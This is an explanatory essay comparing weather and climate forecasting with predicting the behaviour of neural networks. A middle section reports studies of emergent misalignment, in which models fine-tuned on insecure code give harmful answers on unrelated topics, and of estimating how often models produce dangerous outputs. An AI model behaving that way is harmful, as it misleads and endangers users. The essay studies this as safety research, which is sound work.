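$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa ended at about 0.5. If each question has four options and chance agreement is 25%, two models with the same overall score would give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because models this small often guess, and a guess can easily change with the seed.

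Internal structure also repeats broadly across training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models with different seeds and found the same large-scale organisation in each, with differences in detail that the researchers could not explain. Two training runs have different weights but nearly the same loss, much as two simulated Julys have different storms but nearly the same average temperature.

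### Does the seed change how safe a model is?

Training runs can reach the same average score and still produce networks that behave differently outside the tests. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this is a central problem for alignment. Like the three toy functions in the first section, networks can fit the training data equally well but solve the task in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Researchers call this underspecification. It is separate from sensitivity, but it is the reason a tiny change such as a different random seed can affect how a model acts in a situation nobody tested. If all the low-loss networks behaved alike, it would not matter which one the change selected.

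The evidence for this is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code and on sound code, with two seeds each, and had another model grade the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the flawed-code version scored than the sound-code version, for the five models with a significant drop for at least one seed.

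| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count two models as consistently affected and three as affected with one seed only. That count overstates the seed's importance, because a drop of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B qualified while a drop of 0.99 in Llama did not. The sizes of the drops are more informative. The two largest chat models dropped with both seeds, while Llama's drop was twice as large with one seed as with the other. Timing also varied, with Qwen3-235B still safe at step 24 of 40 with one seed but only up to step 12 with the other. Two seeds are too few to estimate the spread.

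*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned in the same way had a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. Part of that spread came from randomness in how the model chose its words. But continued fine-tuning never lowered the harmfulness score of any of the four models, so the general finding held across seeds.

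Other measurements repeat even better. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) examined networks whose output drifts away from the intended distribution of a physical quantity, and the drift was stable across three seeds. A developer who studied such a failure in one training run could expect to see it in another.

If seeds do differ, developers might train several models and keep the safest. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested a version of this idea for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on Mars Frost, another image dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so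 picking a lucky seed works for some tasks but hardly at all for others.

The experiments on large models all varied only the fine-tuning seed, and each pair of runs started from the same trained weights. Varying the seed of the whole training run costs much more. Van der Wal and colleagues list sets of models trained from different seeds, and the largest has ten models with 7 billion weights each, none of them public. How much the safety of a very large model depends on the seed of its original training run is still an open question.

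### Training, answers and agents

Weather has one kind of sensitivity, but people who call neural networks unpredictable may mean any of three. A training run can be sensitive to its starting conditions, a single answer can be sensitive to the prompt or to the random choice of words, and a long series of actions can be sensitive to an early mistake.

The evidence is strongest for training, because Kwok and colleagues could repeat a run exactly except for one change. Training is also the case least like the weather. The atmosphere stays equally sensitive to small disturbances over time, while a network in ordinary training becomes much harder to disturb within the first 1% of the run.

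A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a small change in the prompt has only a limited number of steps in which to grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of chaos to these models, gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers. In small classifiers, Storm and colleagues found in 2023 that sensitivity concentrates along ridges that separate one class of input from another. Most small changes to the input leave the answer the same, but a change near a ridge can flip it. Sensitivity in these classifiers therefore depends on how close the input is to a boundary between classes, whereas in weather small differences generally grow over time.

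Random sampling also makes a model's answers vary. A model produces a probability for each possible next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), and a program draws one at random. Lowering a setting called the temperature, $T$, makes the highest-scoring word more likely to be drawn. If that word scores $\Delta$ higher than its only rival, the odds in its favour are $e^{\Delta/T}$ to 1. With $\Delta = 2$ at every word and $T = 1$, the program draws the favourite 88% of the time, and the chance of drawing it 100 times in a row is about three in a million. At $T = 0.5$ that chance rises to about one in six. Two answers to the same prompt will therefore usually differ, mostly because each word is drawn at random, which doesn't require chaos.

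Generated text can also converge on a repeating pattern. At low temperatures, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gets stuck repeating the same phrase, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Farid also cites work in which a text that was repeatedly paraphrased ended up alternating between two versions, despite random sampling.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as by searching the web or running code, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. If an agent preparing a company's accounts mistakes dollars for euros at the third step, every later total may be wrong. This resembles the weather most closely, because each step's output becomes part of the next step's input, the chain can be long, and nothing guarantees that sensitivity to early steps fades.

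It also has the weakest evidence. Farid cites studies in which errors snowball through multi-step reasoning, and writes the growth of an early error $\delta$ over the next $K$ words as

$$\delta\, e^{\Lambda K}$$

If $\Lambda$ is positive, small errors grow exponentially, as they do in the atmosphere. Farid says that nobody has measured $\Lambda$ for language models in normal use. Jones (2026) found chaos, but in an altered model that feeds back the average of the possible next words instead of one chosen word, which is quite different from how a working agent runs.

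Unlike air, an agent can notice a mistake. If a program fails its test, the agent goes back to fix it, so checking may shrink errors faster than they grow from step to step. Checking may also get the agent stuck. In Farid's experiments, a small reasoning model run below its recommended temperature on school mathematics went over the same step repeatedly until it reached its length limit.

Researchers could settle much of this by running the copying experiment on agents. They would stop an agent partway through a task, copy its entire record, change one word in one copy, and let both copies continue with the same random draws. If changes matter only in the first few steps, agents are like training runs. If a change at step 500 has as large an effect as one at step 5, given equal time to grow, agents are like the weather, and nobody will be able to predict a long task in detail from its beginning.

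## How did weather forecasts improve, and can the method be copied?

Daily forecasts started well short of the two-week limit and have improved steadily. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimate in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measure accuracy by how well the forecast departures from normal pressure patterns for the place and season, about 5 km up, correlate with the real departures. They count a forecast as useful if the correlation is above 60% and highly accurate if it is above 80%.

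Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that errors in ECMWF's five-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up are 40% smaller than in 1985. Near the ground, where hills, snow and cities complicate forecasting, the error fell by 25% over 30 years.

Weather forecasts improved through several changes rather than a single discovery. Bauer and colleagues credit better formulas for processes smaller than the grid, such as clouds, as well as ensembles and better estimates of the starting state. Computers also became faster, and ECMWF's grid spacing shrank from 40 km in 2000 to 9 km in 2016. Forecasters routinely compared forecasts with what happened, a practice called verification, and so learned which changes had helped. The cloud formulas are no use for studying neural networks, but the other methods depend little on the physics of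 the atmosphere.

### Data assimilation

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites don't cover the whole atmosphere, and every measurement contains some error. The previous forecast of current conditions has no gaps, but it also contains errors. Data assimilation combines the measurements and the forecast into one estimate of the current state, called the analysis, weighting each by its usual accuracy.

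One temperature is enough to show how this works. Suppose a model forecast 10 °C for an airport, and its error variance, meaning its average squared error, is 4. The airport's thermometer reads 13 °C and has an error variance of 1. With $x_f$ for the forecast, $y$ for the observation and $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ for their error variances, the analysis is

$$x_a = x_f + K\,(y - x_f), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

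Here $K$ is 4/5, so the analysis moves 80% of the way from the forecast to the thermometer reading and ends at 12.4 °C. If the two errors are unrelated, the analysis has an error variance of $(1-K)\,\sigma_f^2$, or 0.8. That is lower than the thermometer's, so combining a good instrument with even a poor forecast is better than using the instrument alone. The next forecast starts from this analysis, which makes it more useful to combine with the next measurements.

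A weather centre does this for the whole atmosphere at once, and observations arrive at different times. Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits everything observed over a window of, for example, twelve hours. For a single variable it minimises

$$J(x_0) = \frac{(x_0-x_f)^2}{\sigma_f^2} + \sum_k \frac{\big(y_k - M_k(x_0)\big)^2}{\sigma_o^2}$$

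where $M_k(x_0)$ is the value that the model, started from $x_0$, gives at the time of observation $y_k$. With one observation at the start of the window, the minimum is the weighted average above. Vonich and Hakim's search on GraphCast was a relative of this method, run over a month and without the term that keeps the answer near the forecast.

4D-Var took more than ten years to develop, and ECMWF put it into daily use in 1997. It made satellite data much more useful. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere had been much worse than those for the northern, but the two became almost equally good after 1999.

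Assimilation also helps forecasters find out why a forecast failed. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. They traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept only that region close to the analysis, the error over Europe fell by about half.

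The weights in all of these calculations depend on error variances, which forecasters know only from records of past errors. Without those records, a weather centre could still run the equations, but it would have to guess $K$.

(Assimilation may not be essential for ever. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype network that produces a forecast directly from the latest 30 hours of observations, though it uses only some of the available instruments so far.)

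### Ensembles and their spread

The analysis is still slightly wrong, so ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 altered forecasts and one from the unaltered analysis. If it rains in 35 of the 50 altered runs, the chance of rain is 70%.

The small changes to the starting state must be chosen carefully, because purely random ones mostly die away and leave the runs too similar. ECMWF runs its data assimilation several times with altered inputs and uses the differences between the results as a sample of the possible errors in its estimate of the starting state. It adds patterns called singular vectors, the changes that will grow fastest over the next couple of days. During the forecast it also varies uncertain numbers in the formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes, because the model, like the starting state, contains errors.

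The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of its members. If the ensemble is good, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, and the spread should match the typical error of the ensemble average. But an ensemble with the same spread every day could pass that test without showing which days were hard to forecast. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) therefore sort the forecasts by spread and check whether the errors are larger where the spread is larger. The relation is only moderately good one day ahead, but by day six spread is a fairly good guide to error.

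Tuning the spread of an ensemble forecast involves a lot of trial and error. An ECMWF upgrade in November 2024 increased the spread near the ground and clearly improved the temperature and wind forecasts. It also made some individual members rather extreme, so ECMWF will probably reduce the spread again.

### How to score a probability

Probability forecasts can only be judged in groups, because a single forecast of a 70% chance of rain allows for both rain and no rain. A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened for each stated probability. If it rained on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the same holds for the other probabilities, the points lie close to the diagonal and the forecasts are calibrated.

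Calibration is not enough. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

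The table shows ten rain forecasts. The last column gives the penalty for a second forecaster who has the same information but rounds every probability to 0 or 100%.

| Day | Forecast | Rain? | Cost | Cost if rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | no | 0.49 | 1 |
| 5 | 30% | yes | 0.49 | 1 |
| 6 | 30% | no | 0.09 | 0 |
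| 7 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.131** | **0.200** |

Both forecasters were on the wrong side of 50% on days 4 and 5. Rounding lowers the total penalty by 0.33 over the other eight days but raises it by 1.02 over those two, because the score squares each error. Moving a forecast from 70% to 100% lowers the penalty by 0.09 if it rains and raises it by 0.51 if it stays dry. Someone who said 40% every day would have averaged 0.24, worse than either forecaster.

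The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to lie. If the true chance of rain is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she could improve her expected score by exaggerating.

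For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It calculates the squared difference for every possible threshold ("will it be below 11 °C?", "below 12 °C?") and adds them up:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below $z$, and the second term is 1 if $z$ is at least the observed value $y$ and 0 otherwise. If half the members give 10 °C, half give 14 °C and the observed temperature is 12 °C, the CRPS is 1 degree. A single forecast of 10 °C would score 2 degrees. ECMWF counts a temperature forecast as badly wrong if its CRPS is above 5 degrees, and Haiden and colleagues report that the share of such forecasts fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

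Forecasters can check their skill every day and all over the world, which Bauer and colleagues call a fundamental advantage of weather forecasting. The scale of this checking is hard to match. A recent comparison, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), used five months of forecasts for each of the next 15 days at 9,246 weather stations. That is up to 21 million forecasts with known outcomes for each system, although neighbouring stations share much of their weather.

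Some years are easier to forecast than others, so scores can rise even if the model hasn't improved. ECMWF therefore also scores forecasts from ERA5, which uses an old, fixed version of its model. If the current model's scores improve and ERA5's do not, easier weather cannot be the reason.

### Learned weather models in 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running a learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, daily alongside its physics-based ensemble, the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the learned models beat the IFS on most quantities, with errors typically 5–15% lower several days ahead. For rain, the learned models are as accurate as the IFS half a day to a day further ahead, a gain that would take five to ten years at the historical rate. They also predict the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but underestimate their strength.

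Like GraphCast, these networks learned from analyses that data assimilation had produced, and they need a fresh one to start each forecast.

For wind near the ground, Kocsis and Baran found the IFS substantially better than AIFS-ENS at every range from one to fifteen days. ECMWF's advisory committee, by contrast, had credited the learned model with better wind forecasts, especially over Europe and flat land. The grids may explain some of the disagreement. Kocsis and Baran compared each station with the nearest grid point, and the points are about 9 km apart in the IFS and 30 km apart in AIFS. A 30 km square can contain both a valley and a ridge, and the station stands on only one of them. When they statistically corrected each system's forecasts using its past errors, most of the gap disappeared except at short range. This would be expected if much of the gap came from local detail, but they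 did not test that explanation.

dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that Google's WeatherNext 3 has outperformed other leading learned models and ECMWF's traditional system on temperature, wind and humidity. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, is testing it, but its *Exploring future forecasting* still treats such models as a complement to physics-based ones.

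Learned models now have lower average errors for most quantities and use a tiny fraction of the computing power, but their probabilities are less reliable than those averages suggest. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast (Google DeepMind), NeuralGCM (Google, part physics and part network) and AIFS-ENS on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. It counted how often the outcome fell within the range that should contain it 90% of the time. The ranges were generally too narrow, and they missed the outcome more often when the weather was extreme.

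Small ensembles may account for some of this. Asch and colleagues used only 25 members for AIFS-ENS. Even if the real weather behaved like a 26th member, it would fall outside the range of the other 25 about 8% of the time, and a 90% range calculated from them in the usual way would contain it only about 83% of the time. But Asch and colleagues point out that extra members cannot correct errors in the model itself.

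Their remedy is to widen each range by an amount $c$ and adjust $c$ whenever an outcome arrives. For a 90% range, a miss raises $c$ by $0.9\eta$ and a hit lowers it by $0.1\eta$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. One miss cancels nine hits, so the range settles at a width that misses 10% of the time. On average, coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days. The method doesn't require a theory of why the network is overconfident, but it does require the actual outcome every day.

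### Scored forecasts of what an AI model will do

For AI systems, the nearest counterpart to a weather forecast is a forecast of how often a model will do something its developers do not want. Testers may try a thousand requests before release, but users send billions a day afterwards, so a failure too rare to appear in the tests can still happen regularly.

Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere tried to forecast such failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a request produces the unwanted answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. For a specific answer, they can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities that the model gives each word. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only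 one request in $n$ reaches. They found that it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test requests.

Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the unwanted answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent halved, from -8 to -4, as the number of requests grew tenfold. If this continues, one request in 10,000 will have at least a 1 in 100 chance, and one in 100,000 will have at least a 1 in 10 chance. A tester who sent 1,000 requests once each would very probably not see the unwanted answer.

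Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, comparing each forecast with the result on a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Across their settings, forecasts for the single riskiest request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

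However, the average error for the riskiest request was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is usually roughly right but sometimes very wrong, which makes it hard to rely on for safety.

It also assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues checked it on more requests from the same automated generator, but people who want to break a model will try something different.

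In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need from the model itself. They sample from an altered version that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth. They also show that a single answer to a request reveals little about this risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

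Rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Testing many rewordings is like running an ensemble of weather forecasts from altered starting states. The probabilities vary so widely that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. But Angell and colleagues found that estimates for many requests together could predict the average and worst risk on new requests.

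Weather forecasters run an ensemble of forecasts from different starting states because they do not know the exact state of the atmosphere. Networks trained with different random seeds resemble such an ensemble, but they reflect a different uncertainty. A developer knows her network's weights exactly, and ten networks trained from other seeds show her what another training run might have produced. That is useful before training, but less useful for judging the network she is about to release.

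*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes a benchmark that applies proper scoring rules to methods for understanding neural networks. Each method has to predict a network's behaviour in four settings of increasing difficulty. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, a simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers had a Brier score of 0.501 on unfamiliar data (lower is better). Predictions based on the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104.

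The paper describes 0.501 as chance level. By the formula above, always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so either the paper adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, as some versions of the score do, or the predictions were confident and wrong about half the time. One small model is not enough to draw conclusions about interpretability in general. The proposal is still good, because it would finally give bad scores to methods that cannot predict anything.

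### What AI developers would need

Weather forecasters agree on what to forecast. They have scored forecasts of the same pressure surface since 1981, and a degree is the same everywhere. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare the ensembles of global weather centres for two decades. ECMWF also runs a public competition, the AI Weather Quest. According to Envision (2026), a company that won a recent round, teams submit probabilities for temperature, pressure and rain every week, and the organisers score them against the weather that follows.

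Forecasts of AI behaviour have no agreed list of quantities to predict. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if another model scores it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a different judge or cut-off would give a different rate of harmful answers. Developers could still agree on an imperfect list and keep to it. Meteorologists judge their forecasts by the pressure surface at 5 km, even though that isn't what people want to know about the weather.

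A popular chatbot produces more answers in a day than the world's weather stations produce readings, so there are plenty of outcomes. But somebody has to judge whether each answer was harmful, which a thermometer reading doesn't require, and companies seldom publish the results. Rare failures also need a different score. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, a forecaster who says it is impossible has an expected Brier score only $10^{-12}$ worse than one who gives the correct figure. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives a penalty of $-\log p$ when an event with forecast probability $p$ happens, so the penalty is infinite if an event that was forecast as impossible happens. Even with this score, checking a one-in-a-million forecast takes millions of outcomes.

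The hardest advantage to copy is that the atmosphere keeps obeying the same laws, so forecasters still benefit from correcting a mistake in 1990. Companies replace or retrain their AI models every few months, and the next version may not have the same errors. ECMWF had a mild form of this problem in May 2026, when it upgraded the physics-based system that produces its analyses. Although the weather had not changed, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the learned models did worse when they started from the new analyses.

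They retrained the models on the old data together with five months of trial data from the new system, which worked better than a final round of training on the new data alone. The retrained model made better forecasts than its predecessor when both started from the new analyses, but its Arctic temperature errors, measured against the analyses, were still up to 30% larger than before the change.

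AI companies could use the airport thermometer arithmetic in the same way. Suppose an old chatbot failed on 4% of some kind of request, and past releases have typically changed that rate by 2 percentage points. The new version fails on 8 of 100 test requests, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The weight on the test is then $4/(4+7.4)$, or 0.35, and the best estimate for the new version is about 5.4%. The calculation is quick, but the 2-point figure has to come from a record of how much earlier releases changed, which a company has only if it asked each version the same questions and kept the answers.

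## What can climate models teach about conditions nobody has tested?

A record of past errors helps us judge new predictions only while new cases resemble old ones. Climate scientists cannot count on that, because they want to know how warm the Earth will be in 2100, with more carbon dioxide in the air than at any time since people began measuring temperature. They also have to wait decades to learn whether they were right. Anyone planning for AI systems more capable than today's has much the same problem.

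### Why the two-week limit does not apply to climate

Climate is the statistics of weather over decades. These statistics hardly depend on the state of the atmosphere today, but they do respond to a forcing, which is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. In 1975 Lorenz called the ability to predict this response "predictability of the second kind", to distinguish it from ordinary forecasting.

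The simplest climate model fits on one line:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

$T$ is the warming since the forcing began, $F$ is the forcing in watts per square metre, and $C$ is the heat capacity, most of which is in the oceans. $\lambda$ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when this extra loss equals the forcing, so the final warming is $F/\lambda$, which does not depend on the starting state. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.9, so if $\lambda$ is 1.3 the Earth ends up 3 °C warmer. Climate scientists call the final warming from a doubling the equilibrium climate sensitivity.

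Researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States used a full climate model to simulate the years 1920 to 2100 40 times, changing the starting air temperatures by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree between runs. The runs soon had different weather, and some regions had quite different trends for decades, but the planet as a whole warmed by nearly the same amount every time.

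$\lambda$ is difficult to estimate because it depends on how clouds respond to warming. If warming thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight, the Earth absorbs more heat and $\lambda$ shrinks. Every modelling group has to choose an approximate formula for clouds, and groups choose differently. This creates structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the form of the model rather than its starting values. Running one model 40 times cannot reveal it, because all 40 runs use the same cloud formula.

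### Many models, one set of experiments

The World Climate Research Programme started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995. In its sixth phase, CMIP6, modelling centres around the world agreed to run the same core experiments. In one, outside conditions such as greenhouse gas levels and sunlight stay constant for several centuries. In others, carbon dioxide quadruples at once or rises by 1% a year, which doubles it in 70 years. The centres also simulate 1850 to 2014 with the known emissions and volcanic eruptions, and then several scenarios for the future. They publish the output in a common format. Because every model gets the same greenhouse gases, differences in warming come from the models themselves, apart from a little random variation.

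Prescribing the greenhouse gases also helps scientists check old projections, because they can separate errors in the climate model from errors in the assumed emissions. Zeke Hausfather and co-authors examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 agreed with the warming that followed. Some of the others had assumed the wrong emissions. Once they corrected for this, 14 of the 17 agreed.

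The CMIP6 models also disagreed more about climate sensitivity than the previous phase's models did. Mark Zelinka and co-authors calculated the sensitivity of 27 CMIP6 models and found values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous phase. Ten of the 27 were above 4.5 °C. In the one-line model, the CMIP6 range corresponds to $\lambda$ between about 2.2 and 0.7. Most of the increase in sensitivity since the previous phase came from clouds outside the tropics. Several of the most sensitive models also warmed faster than the planet had in recent decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, put the sensitivity very likely between 2 and 5 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. It based this on observations and past climates rather than simply averaging the models with equal weight.

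One vote each would be wrong even without the hot models, because many of them are relatives. The Norwegian and Taiwanese models descend from an American one, and the Australian one uses the British atmosphere code. If the errors of $N$ equally good models have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 30 models and an assumed correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.9. Collecting a thousand such models would only raise it to 2.

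Related climate models can agree and all be wrong. Since about 1980 the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled slightly while the west has warmed, but most models simulate warming in both, often more in the east. Relying on the majority of models would give the wrong answer there.

One cleverer way to use the spread among models is an emergent constraint, a relation across models between something measurable today and something in the future. In 2006, Alex Hall and Xin Qu found that models that melt more snow each spring also lose more reflective snow as the climate warms. Satellites can measure the spring melt, so scientists can use the relation to judge which models' projections to believe. This relation has a good physical explanation, but a researcher who tests 1,000 unrelated quantities against a few dozen models should expect about 50 to pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. When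 Manuel Schlund and co-authors tested eleven published constraints on climate sensitivity with the CMIP6 models, most of the relations were weaker than in the models that had suggested them.

The new phase, CMIP7, keeps the core experiments running continuously and adds a smaller, faster set for the next IPCC report. It measures each model's forcing separately, which helps to show whether two models differ in $F$ or in $\lambda$. It also gives more weight to runs in which the model is given emissions and calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Earlier runs often took the concentration as given, so the new runs widen the spread between models but reflect the uncertainty better. A shared software package will compare each simulation with observations as it arrives, though the models will still not be independent of one another.

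### Do learned models fail when records fall?

Physics-based models rely on equations that don't change when the weather breaks a historical record. A learned weather model is trained on only a few decades of past weather, so one might expect it to do worse in conditions those decades didn't include, which record-breaking weather tests directly.

Zhongwei Zhang and co-authors first tested learned weather models on record-breaking events at a global scale. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each place in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then examined later events that broke these records. Three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, did better. Zhang and co-authors concluded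 that learned models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

These learned models may also miss records because they give one number and train mostly on squared error, which is lowest when they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record for a town is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and will otherwise reach 37 °C. The average is 38.5 °C, so even a model that predicts averages perfectly will forecast no record. If we check only the days when the record fell, its forecasts will be 3.5 °C too low. Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happened rewards people who predict disaster every day, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

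Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested this explanation, with Zhang among the authors. They compared HRES with three learned models on the same 708 starting times in 2022 and changed only the scoring. One score was the squared error on days when a record fell. Another covers every day but counts only what happens beyond the record $t$. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ it is

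$$s(x,y) = (y-t)_+^2 - (x-t)_+^2 - 2(y-x)(x-t)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a record of 40 °C, a forecast of 39 on a day that reaches 41 costs 1, and a forecast of 41 on a day that reaches 39 costs 3. The first score would charge 4 for the miss and nothing for the false alarm.

HRES generally won on the first score, as Zhang had found. On the second, all three learned models beat it clearly at longer ranges. The results for heat records show why:

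| Model | Records it missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Record forecasts per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES predicts heat records too often, and the learned models predict them too seldom. Biegert and colleagues found that, after statistical correction, all four models contained roughly the same information about extremes. So neither score is neutral. A city that opens cooling centres when forecasters expect a record would rather have false alarms than misses, but the second score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily.

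Comparing ensembles is fairer than comparing single forecasts, because an ensemble can give a record a 30% chance instead of predicting that it will or won't happen. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an operational version of GenCast and with Google's WeatherNext 2 on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the records were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, compared with 9 to 21% for the learned ensembles. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for records were 21 and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble reduced the share of records above all its members by as much as using the learned ensembles did, but improved its Brier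 score by only 14%.

Those results depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Counting each grid point and time separately, ECMWF's operational analysis contains about 796,000 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Against ERA5, most of the learned models' advantage disappeared, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble was better. Wessel and colleagues then used 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles were ahead again by 7 to 19%. The station result is the most persuasive, since neither kind of model trains directly on those readings.

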